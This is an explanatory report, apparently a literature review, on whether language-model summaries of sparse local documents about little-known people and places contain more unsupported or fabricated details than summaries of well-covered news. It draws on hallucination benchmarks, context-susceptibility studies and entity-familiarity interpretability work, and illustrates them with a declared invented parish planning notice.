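# Faithful AI summaries of thin sources about little-known people and places

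## What it means to summarize faithfully when the subject is unknown to the model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can shorten a long document to a few sentences. Such a summary is useful only if a reader can rely on it without going back to the original. Researchers have spent years measuring how often models add things that the original does not contain. Much of that work uses BBC and CNN articles about politicians, athletes and companies, subjects that are also common in the models' training text.

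A model has probably learned nothing about the people in a village planning notice or the transcript of a school-board meeting. Such local documents also tend to leave out things an outsider would want to know, such as a councillor's first name or why a vote went the way it did. Local newsrooms have begun trying models on this kind of material, so it matters in practice whether the summaries contain more invented details than summaries of well-covered news, and where those details come from.

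### How a model writes a summary

A language model handles text as tokens, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines as words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop for language models in general. The loop has no separate step for looking up or checking facts.

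When the task is a summary, the probabilities depend on the document, but not only on the document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, write the choice of the token at position *t* as

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

Here *c* is the source document, *x* is the instruction ("Summarize the article in one sentence"), and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the summary written so far. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Whatever the model retains from training enters through θ. Shi and colleagues call this prior knowledge; other papers call it parametric knowledge. It includes facts, such as the name of a head of government, and looser regularities, such as which first names are common or the reasons councils usually give for opposing a building.

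The document and the model's training both influence every token. When the document supplies the next word, such as a surname, the model will usually follow it. When the document doesn't, training has more influence. For example, Shi and colleagues tested a model on an obituary of an Irish actor. The passage they print calls him only "Lally" and gives no age. Using the ordinary method of drawing tokens, the model wrote, "Westminister actor Pat Lally died in hospital on Tuesday night aged 82". The hospital and the Tuesday are in the article, but the actor was Mick Lally, who was 64.

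Chance also plays a part. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. This was a closed-book question, one that a model must answer from prior knowledge with no document supplied. Such a question strongly prompts the model to answer, whereas a summary can use "Councillor Pettifer" if the source gives no first name. So evidence that models guess when asked about an obscure person does not by itself show that they will guess when summarizing a document about that person.

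### Faithful, factual, or neither

A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it. Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is whether a statement is true, regardless of whether the source contains it. If a notice gives the wrong date, a faithful summary of it will repeat the error.

A summary can also add correct details that its source lacks. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The model's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

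A summary can depart from its source by contradicting it or by making an unsupported addition, which is a statement the source neither states nor implies. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) made this division standard for summaries. An unsupported addition that is also false is a fabrication, so "Pat" Lally is a fabrication, but "Jean-Claude" Juncker is not, because the added name is correct. Rewording and inference are allowed, and the 2020 study does not count anything a reader can infer from the document as an error.

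The notice below is invented, as are the village and the councillor. It runs to 70 words.

> Little Aldersby Parish Council. Planning application 0117: conversion of the former chapel on Mill Lane into two dwellings. The planning committee considered the application on Tuesday 3 March. Cllr Pettifer proposed that the council object. The committee voted in favour of the motion. The clerk will send the objection to the district planning office. Residents may send their own comments to the same office, in writing, until Friday 27 March.

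Four sentences that a model might write about it, also invented, fall out as follows.

| Summary sentence | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parish planning committee voted to object to turning the old chapel on Mill Lane into two homes. | Supported | The wording is new, but a vote for Pettifer's motion is a vote to object. |
| The committee approved the conversion of the chapel. | Contradiction | The committee voted to object to the conversion. |
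| Councillor Margaret Pettifer proposed the objection. | Unsupported addition | The notice gives no first name. |
| The committee objected because of worries about parking on Mill Lane. | Unsupported addition | The notice gives no reason. |

The contradiction is an easy mistake to make, because "voted in favour" does appear in the notice, a few words away from the application. An attentive reader checking the notice would catch it. The two additions are harder to spot because nothing in the notice conflicts with them. Even a single word can be an unsupported addition, as "unanimously" would be in "voted unanimously", because the notice gives no vote count.

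We can't tell from the notice alone whether either addition is a fabrication. Pettifer's first name may be Margaret, and a call to the parish clerk would settle that. The reason is harder to check. Parking is a common complaint about new housing, and one or two members may have had it in mind, but the committee may not have recorded a reason.

Cao and colleagues use two probabilities that can describe the difference between "Pettifer" and "Margaret". A name's prior probability is the one a model gives it from the rest of the summary alone, and its posterior probability is the one the model gives it with the source as well. "Pettifer" should have a tiny prior, because almost any surname can follow "Councillor", and a high posterior. "Margaret" gains almost nothing from the notice, and no training text pairs the name with a councillor in Little Aldersby, so its two probabilities should both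 be low and close together. "Jean-Claude" presumably also gains little from an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", but its prior before "Juncker" is already high because so much of the training text pairs the two.

### What counts as true when nobody has written it down

Researchers disagree on whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus in 2020, but they accepted that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual. Cao and colleagues also argue that additions like Juncker's title help the reader. The two studies found very different shares of true additions, although both used BBC articles. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90 percent of unsupported additions to be wrong. Cao and colleagues examined names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries from a newer model, BART, and counted 441 additions as true and 421 as not. Different models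 and units of counting probably explain much of the gap.

The tolerant position is much weaker for little-known people because it depends on the model having learned the right background, and the model has learned none about Pettifer. Any true addition would be luck, or at best a good guess based on what is usually true.

Summaries of obscure subjects also raise a problem of measurement. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives precise definitions of how a summary sentence can relate to its source. Let *D* be the document and *E* be outside knowledge. The document supports a sentence *s* if *D* implies *s*, and contradicts it if *D* implies that *s* is false. If *D* implies neither, but *D* and *E* together imply *s*, the sentence is "Out-Dependent". In the paper's example, a golf article says that Jack Nicklaus wears "a green jacket", and a summary says that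 he wins the Masters Tournament. To someone who follows golf these are the same fact, but to anyone else the summary has added something. If *D* and *E* together still do not imply *s*, and *D* does not rule it out, the sentence is "Fabricated".

In theory *E* is everything true, but in practice it is whatever the annotators could find with a Bing search. They had to cite a web page for every sentence they marked Out-Dependent. Cao and colleagues similarly marked a name non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. This is not a problem for Juncker, but it could get a correct first name for Pettifer labelled a fabrication because no website lists the members of the parish council. If applied to local documents, labels of this kind would overstate, by an unknown amount, how often models invent falsehoods about obscure people.

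Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that one can check a summary against its source without a separate record of the truth, whereas an open question needs a known answer. A comparison between famous and obscure subjects is therefore more reliable when it counts unsupported additions than when it counts fabrications. The source and the summary contain all the evidence for that count, but making it is still not trivial. Ding and colleagues put GPT-5's rate of unfaithful sentences at about 6 percent, and found that roughly another 9 percent of sentences across all their models could be confirmed only with outside knowledge.

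### The trouble with "hallucination"

Most research papers use the word "hallucination" for several of these things. Suppose Pettifer's first name really is Margaret. The name in the summary is still a hallucination by the definition in Maynez and colleagues, because the document does not support it, but not by the main definition in Kalai and colleagues, which covers only plausible falsehoods.

Papers also disagree on how to subdivide hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither confirm nor refute. This report calls these contradictions and unsupported additions, respectively. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which also has Ziwei Ji as an author, keeps both terms but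 defines them differently. There, "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the training data, and "intrinsic" covers both text that contradicts the input and text that the input does not support.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show that researchers in two fields can judge the same answer differently. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open questions might call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that every test state which "reference world" it judges against. For a summary, that world is the source document. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large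 Language Models*, takes the overlapping classification schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. Until it does, a hallucination rate means little without its definition, and rates from closed-book questions and from summaries may have almost nothing in common.

### Unknown subjects and thin documents

The phrase "obscure local story" can mean that the subject has low coverage, that the source is sparse, or both. A low-coverage subject is a person, place or event that appears rarely or never in a model's training text. A sparse source is a document that contains little information or omits details a reader would expect.

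| | Full source | Sparse source |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-covered subject** | A long newspaper report on a presidential debate | A two-line palace statement that the King has cancelled a visit |
| **Low-coverage subject** | The full transcript of a three-hour school-board meeting | The 70-word notice from Little Aldersby |

Length is only a rough guide to how sparse a source is. A school-board transcript can run to 30,000 words without including the first name of the parent who spoke longest.

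The Juncker and Lally summaries show why the distinction matters. Both articles left out a first name, and in each case the model supplied one, correctly for Juncker but wrongly for Lally. Two summaries from different models can't show how often this happens, and Lally was a household name in Ireland. Still, they suggest that a gap in the source leads a model to add a detail, and that the training text affects which detail it adds.

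Local documents tend to fall in the bottom right-hand cell, where the subject is little known and the source is thin. Comparing summaries of village notices with summaries of long national news reports can't show whether a difference comes from the subject's fame or the fullness of the source, because both vary, so a fair test needs to hold one of them constant.

Research suggests four views of what happens when a model summarizes a thin source about a subject it doesn't know. The first is that the model fabricates more because it has no facts to draw on and guesses, as models did in *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) when asked about things that do not exist. The second is that having no prior knowledge makes the model keep to the source. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) found that the text in front of a model sways its answers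 more when the names are unfamiliar. The third is that familiar names and patterns replace unfamiliar facts. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), for example, a model turned Jung Lee, a French writer born in Paris, into a South Korean one. The fourth is that thin sources and demands for length are to blame, whoever the subject is. This view draws on work such as *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), in which models often wrote summaries of topics that the documents never discussed.

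Few authors have argued any of these views about local news specifically, and the experiments behind them used invented terms, encyclopedia entries and test collections rather than parish notices. The four views only partly conflict. The first two do, because obscurity cannot both raise and lower the rate of fabrication in the same kind of summary. But a thin source could do harm whichever of them is right, and a model could follow the notice from Little Aldersby closely except for the word "Margaret".

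## The view that obscure subjects bring more fabrication

The argument for this view combines two findings. Language models often make up answers when asked about obscure subjects without a source document. They also add details to summaries, and some of these are true because the model learned them in training. A model has learned nothing about Councillor Pettifer, so any detail it adds about the councillor is likely to be wrong. Even if a model added details to all its summaries at the same rate, its summaries of village notices would therefore probably contain more falsehoods than its summaries of well-known subjects.

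### Rare facts and closed-book questions

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect errors about rare facts. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays don't, and knowing a thousand of them is no help with the next. The paper compares producing a statement with the easier job of sorting statements, half of them true and half false. It derives, roughly,

$$\text{error rate in producing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

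A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess at random whether a claimed date is right, so its error rate in sorting such claims is one half. The formula then implies that nearly every date it produces for that person will be wrong. The paper also estimates that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

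Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues think this is a large part of why models still guess.

Two studies from 2022 measured how much rarity matters, using the models of the time. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000. To test whether rare questions were simply harder, the researchers also trained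 a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had done badly on those too.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) created roughly 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, three models of very different sizes scored 15, 16 and 19 percent. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

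Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that larger models have improved on average while failures on rare knowledge persist. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between two scientists from their names alone. In all eight settings, error rates were lower when at least one of the two was in the top 1 percent by fame. In one GPT setting, the rate was 5.1 percent instead of 10.9.

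The two 2022 studies count both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance as failures. They therefore establish that models have little knowledge of rare subjects, but not that models make things up about them.

### Answers about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen measured invention directly, by asking models about 62,411 things that don't exist. They made the names from pieces of real ones, which produced terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash". They then discarded every name that occurs in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply that treats such a thing as real is an invention, and the hallucination rate is the share of replies that do so. These are the rates, in percent, for some of the models on a subset of 1,200 invented events, creative works and places:

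| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

Most models did much worse when the question assumed the thing existed. When asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York. Llama's low rates are probably partly due to general caution, since it also declined relatively often to answer questions about common, real things. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than its predecessor on all four questions, so newer models aren't necessarily safer here.

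Councillor Pettifer is supposed to be a real person, so these results matter only if models treat rare real things much as they treat invented ones. Jung and Gonen tested this with real names that occur in Dolma at most 15 times and others that occur at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare things, but only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. When they declined, models also tended to express the same kinds of doubt about invented and rare things, while with common things they more often accepted that the thing existed and said that the question didn't apply to it.

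I expect a parish councillor's name to fall at the rare end of that scale, if it appears in the training text at all. The correlation is good evidence that models respond similarly to rare and nonexistent things. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because the comparison counted only whether models declined to answer, and an answer about a real thing may be correct. Jung and Gonen also left people out of the benchmark for privacy reasons.

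### What a document changes

A model asked for a summary is given a document, which greatly affects what it can get right. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the 300 words of Wikipedia text around the answer, the models no longer struggled with rare facts and were most accurate on the rarest ones. People show the same pattern, probably because questions about rare facts tend to be simpler. A model that has never come across Little Aldersby should therefore have no special difficulty reporting that the committee met on 3 March.

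But the Wikipedia passage always contained the answer, whereas the problem with a thin notice is what it leaves out. Mallen and colleagues tested something a little closer to that. A search program picked one Wikipedia paragraph for each question, and the paragraph was often useless. GPT-3 failed on 49 percent of the questions both with and without the paragraph, and the paragraph contained the answer to only 11 percent of those questions. A model summarizing the Little Aldersby notice is in much the same position with Pettifer's first name, which it doesn't know and can't find in the notice. Again, the scoring doesn't show how often GPT-3 made something up.

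Rarity may matter less in other tasks that start from a text. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching medical phrases to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. Models invented more codes for rarer concepts, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.04, so rarity explained well under 1 percent of the variation. This counterexample is limited because the codes are arbitrary numbers, which are hard to memorize even for common diseases, and because the study measured rarity by how often each concept appears in hospital discharge summaries, not in training text.

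Based on the closed-book studies, a detail about an obscure person is likely to be wrong if the model supplies it from memory, but the studies don't show how often summaries contain such details.

### True additions depend on what the model has learned

The other half of the argument is about additions that happen to be true. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in BART's summaries. The source articles supported 68 percent of them, and 2 percent misrepresented something in the article. The remaining 862 were unsupported additions, and 51 percent of those were true.

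One summary adds a true detail when it says an abandoned chameleon was found in "a Cardiff park". The article mentions only Marl Park, which is in Cardiff. Another summary adds a false detail by placing the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe". The siege took place at the Lindt café.

To tell such cases apart automatically, Cao and colleagues hid each name and used one model to estimate its probability without the article (the prior) and another to estimate it with the article (the posterior). The posterior averaged 0.76 for supported names, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. A simple classifier then compared each name with the 20 most similar labelled examples, using both probabilities and whether the name appeared in the article. It correctly classified names as factual or not about 91 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for checking only whether the name appeared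 in the article.

The second model gave the true additions much higher probabilities than the false ones, although the article stated neither. The high probabilities came largely from its training on BBC articles and their summaries. A model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles gave many of the true additions low probabilities. The researchers searched similar training articles for the names whose probabilities differed most between the two models, and found them 2.2 times on average in the BBC set and 0.8 times in the CNN and Daily Mail set. As this view supposes, additions come out true when the training text has covered the subject.

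Maynez and colleagues found something similar in an older comparison of two summarizers. PTGEN was trained only on BBC articles and their summaries, while BERTS2S was first trained on a large body of general text. PTGEN made unsupported additions in 63 percent of its summaries and BERTS2S in 64 percent. The additions by BERTS2S, the model with more prior knowledge, were true more often but still very rarely, at 6.6 percent against 2.2 percent for PTGEN.

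A subject's fame is less closely tied to the accuracy of its summary than this suggests. Marl Park is little known, but the article quotes RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh arm of an animal charity, which makes Cardiff an obvious guess for the park's location. The Sydney siege made headlines around the world, yet BART got the café wrong. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that models answering closed-book questions did well at naming a subject's country, however obscure the subject, apparently because names offer clues. For obscure subjects, then, accuracy depends a lot on the kind of detail. A summary that puts Little Aldersby in England would probably be right, but one that supplies the name "Margaret" is much less likely to be correct.

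### More fabrication from the same number of additions

If a model makes *a* unsupported additions per 100 summaries, and a share *t* of them is true, the number of fabrications is

$$f = a(1 - t)$$

Suppose a model makes 10 additions per 100 summaries whatever the subject, and 60 percent of those additions are true for famous subjects but 5 percent for obscure ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for local news.

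| Subject | Additions per 100 summaries | Share true | Fabrications per 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Obscure | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |

Fabrications more than double, although the model makes 10 unsupported additions in each group. A check of faithfulness alone would therefore find no difference between the two groups.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the 60 percent, the share of additions about famous subjects that are true. If that share were 51 percent, as in Cao and colleagues' sample, fabrications could only about double, even if every addition about an obscure subject were false. If it were 6.6 percent, as for BERTS2S, they could rise by only about 7 percent, because nearly all the additions about famous subjects would already be false. Neither study sorted its articles by how well known the subjects were, so these figures are rough guides. Today's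 models contain far more factual knowledge than BERTS2S did, so 51 percent is the more plausible figure, and the gap between famous and obscure subjects could widen as models learn more about the famous ones.

This part of the argument requires only that models add something to their summaries, not that they add more when the subject is obscure. They still add things, but apparently much less than they used to. BART made 862 additions in 800 summaries. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination across several tasks, examined summaries from the more capable of its models and found 17 unsupported additions, 11 of them from a single small model, OLMo 7B. At one addition per 100 summaries, the shares in the table would give 0.4 fabrications per 100 for famous subjects and 0.95 for obscure ones. The ratio is the same as at BART's rate, but the difference is now about one extra fabrication in 180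 summaries. A newsroom that publishes 20 summaries a week would print one more falsehood about every nine weeks if its subjects were obscure rather than famous and nobody caught the error.

The most doubtful assumption is that a model adds as much about Little Aldersby as it does about the European Commission. The second view is that a model stays closer to the source when its training data contained nothing about the subject. If that is right, the effect would be smaller and could even reverse. Given the shares in the table, it would disappear if additions for such subjects fell from 10 to about 4.2 per 100 summaries.

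## The view that knowing nothing makes a model keep to the source

The second, opposite view is that a model keeps to the source because it has learned nothing about Councillor Pettifer. Facts from training can replace what a document says. A model that has read thousands of articles about a prime minister may repeat an outdated detail even when the article in front of it gives the current one. It has no outdated details about Pettifer, so when the notice says that Pettifer proposed the objection, the model has no fact from training to use instead.

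Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with two example sentences. If a model is given "Harry hugged Voldemort" and asked how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are, it will probably rely on what it has learned about their enmity. If the sentence is "Susie hugged Alia", the model has little information about the pair except the hug.

This argument is mainly about contradictions. It gives a reason to expect that a model will report Pettifer's proposal correctly. There is much less evidence for the further conclusion that the model won't add a first name missing from the notice.

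### Measuring how far a text moves a model

Du and colleagues define two scores. Let *q* be a question about a particular person, place or thing, *c* a text that the model reads before the question, and *a* a possible answer. The persuasion score of the text is

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

Here $p(a \mid c, q)$ is the probability the model gives an answer after reading that text, and $p(a \mid q)$ is the same probability averaged over all the texts in the experiment. The score is zero if the text leaves the probabilities at their average, and it rises the further the text moves them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score, weighted by how often each text comes up:

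$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q)$$

Suppose a model reads one of two equally likely texts and is then asked whether a politician belongs to Labour or the Conservatives. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text | "Labour" for Tony Blair | Persuasion (nats) | "Labour" for Pettifer | Persuasion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… belongs to Labour" | 95% | 0.017 | 90% | 0.368 |
| "… belongs to the Conservatives" | 85% | 0.012 | 10% | 0.368 |
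| Average | 90% | 0.014 | 50% | 0.368 |

For Pettifer and the first text, the calculation is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368. The persuasion figures in the bottom row are the susceptibility scores. The model mostly ignores a false statement about Blair but accepts whatever it reads about Pettifer. If the texts made the model certain of Pettifer's party, the score would be ln 2, or about 0.693.

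Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of question, such as what a place's official language is, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each kind they used 50 real names, such as Adele, and 50 that GPT-4 had made up, such as "Udo König". They gave the model short texts that stated or denied an answer. In Pythia-6.9b, an open model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to these texts than answers about invented names for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open, and for 61 when it was yes-or-no. The gap generally grew with model size, and it was not significant in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23.

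If that pattern holds for today's much larger models, the gap between famous and obscure subjects should be wider now. But it would have widened because larger models resist new information about famous subjects more than smaller ones did, and that does not improve a summary of the Little Aldersby notice.

A high susceptibility score also doesn't show that a model is faithful, because the score counts any change in its answers, in any direction and in response to any text. Each name appeared in only 6 of the 600 texts for its kind of question. A model that changes its answer about Pettifer after reading about a different councillor is susceptible, but it isn't keeping to the source. For at least 95 percent of the kinds of open question, texts that mentioned the name in the question did move models more than texts that didn't, but the susceptibility score combines responses to both.

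*Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes the finding look less secure. The team tested 14 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. By the original measure, models were still less susceptible to context about real names than about invented ones, but only slightly. A faster approximation showed no difference, which the team says may be due to a flaw in the approximation. Larger models were no less susceptible on average than smaller ones, and training to follow instructions made models more susceptible. On open questions, Llama 3 8B scored 0.58 without that training and 0.66 with it. Newsrooms use models with this training, so the difference between Blair and Pettifer may be smaller in those models than Pythia's results imply.

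Researchers also disagree about whether familiarity with a fact makes a model resist a text that contradicts it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to adopt the text's answer for facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which used questions from the collection by Mallen and colleagues, how often a model had seen a fact mattered more than how often the fact had been revised. The paper concludes that which factor matters more depends on the field of knowledge. It also notes that the instruction should matter, since "Based on this document" calls for the document's answer even if the model learned a different one. Du and colleagues put the text before the question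 without such an instruction, whereas a request for a summary is more explicit that the model should follow the text.

### Old facts in summaries of new articles

The office a famous politician holds is well known and liable to change, so on either account a model should be less likely to follow a source that reports a new one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in summaries in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* Their benchmark, TempoSum, includes BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians and offices for which the database Wikidata records a change after 2019. The main model, PEGASUS, was trained only on text from 2019 or earlier.

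A 2021 CNN article opens with "President Joe Biden's mission" to speed up vaccinations. In its summary, PEGASUS wrote, "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders to speed up vaccine distribution". The model replaced the article's correct title with the one Biden held when the model's training text was written.

The researchers labelled summaries by hand, with two people reading each one. They called a statement outdated if it had once been true but the article didn't support it. To see what general training contributes, they compared PEGASUS with a model trained only on news articles and their summaries. On the newer BBC articles, 39.81 percent of PEGASUS's summaries contained something outdated, against 33.33 percent for the other model. On the CNN articles, the figures were 3.94 percent for PEGASUS and 4.72 percent for the other model.

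Cheang and colleagues take the BBC result as evidence that general training leads a model to insert old facts, but the difference could easily be chance. The percentages fit 43 and 36 summaries out of 108, apparently the number on which the two readers agreed, so the difference is seven summaries. The CNN difference, of about one summary, goes the other way. General training also had a clear benefit, cutting the share of BBC summaries with unverifiable statements from 67.59 to 24.07 percent.

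The gap between BBC and CNN articles is far larger, and Cheang and colleagues trace it to the examples the models were trained on. Many of the BBC summaries contain names missing from their articles, so a model trained on them learns to add names. The CNN summaries mostly reuse the article's wording. Given a 2020 BBC article that mentions "the prime minister" and, separately, Boris Johnson, PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron". How often a famous person's past gets into a summary therefore depends heavily on what the model has learned about summaries, as well as about the person.

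The researchers also tried two training methods meant to make PEGASUS more faithful. CLIFF trains a model to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, and ENT encourages it to copy names from the article. For the newer articles, the table gives the percentage of summaries with each problem.

| Model | BBC, outdated | BBC, any unsupported content | CNN, outdated | CNN, any unsupported content |
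|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 39.81 | 61.11 | 3.94 | 10.24 |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 25.00 | 41.67 | 6.30 | 18.11 |
| PEGASUS with ENT | 44.44 | 61.11 | 3.93 | 40.94 |

CLIFF helped on BBC articles but did harm on CNN ones. ENT didn't help on either, perhaps because its software recognizes only proper names and so can't copy "the prime minister". Automatic scores would have been a poor guide to these effects. On the newer articles, scores from FactCC, a program that checks summaries for consistency with their sources, correlated with human judgments at only 0.14 for the BBC and 0.24 for CNN. QAFactEval, which checks a summary by generating and answering questions, did better but reached only 0.32 and 0.38.

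TempoSum fits the second view in one respect, because a model can't give Pettifer a former title that it never learned. But all the articles are about offices and politicians prominent enough to have a Wikidata record, so the benchmark measures how a subject's fame can harm a summary and includes no obscure subjects for comparison.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, made such a comparison, using questions instead of summaries. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and made ten versions of each with invented names, dates and numbers. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered the same questions about the real and invented versions. When a question required some reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details, all nine did significantly worse on the invented versions. They would have done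 at least as well if unfamiliar names made models read more faithfully. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7 points even on questions whose answers the text stated outright.

The models rarely gave the answer from the real version, so they weren't adding Apollo facts to the invented story. Part of the gap is probably because memory helped them with the real versions, where it agrees with the text. A model that doesn't know a subject loses that help, along with the interference from memory. It may therefore misread who voted for what in a village notice, even though it has no memory of the vote that conflicts with the notice.

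### Names the model does not recognize

Another argument for the second view comes from research on how models process unfamiliar names. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. They found a group of connected patterns that is active by default and leads the model to say it has too little information to answer. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a pattern for known names suppresses that default and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't trigger the suppression, and the model declines to say which sport he plays.

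To check this, the researchers artificially activated the pattern for a known answer, and the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen naturally if a model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Recognition switches off the default, and the model makes something up. On this account, a model is less likely to make things up about a wholly unknown councillor than about a slightly known one, such as a former mayor whose name appears in a few old articles.

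However, this default comes from training. When the same researchers ran Claude as a base model and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had already found internal patterns for known and unknown names that could make a chat model decline to answer or make up an answer. They identified these patterns using the base version of the model, which suggests that chat training used an existing mechanism. A model can therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar without becoming more cautious.

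Newer models differ a great deal in whether they act on internal signs that a name is unfamiliar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked models about Polish people and places. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer about 24 percent of well-known athletes and about 73 percent of obscure or invented ones. When a pattern for unfamiliarity was added to its internal activity, it declined to answer about any of the well-known athletes. With the opposite pattern added, it stopped declining for the obscure or invented ones and fluently invented biographies. The largest models tested from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never declined in 1,600 answers each. Yet a simple classifier could use their internal activity to tell real names from invented ones, scoring 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

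How often Gemma declined also depended on the kind of subject. It declined 52 to 64 percent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent for cities. A model that followed this pattern would decline much less often for Little Aldersby than for Pettifer.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts and got about two thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, for example, it confidently named the wrong man. Kazei concludes that a cue in the question, usually a recent year, triggered the refusals, rather than the model's own uncertainty.

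None of these studies covered summaries. In a summary, the equivalent of Claude's answer about Batkin would be to leave out Pettifer's first name, and the experiments don't show whether the same mechanism would lead a model to do that.

### When the text leaves the fact out

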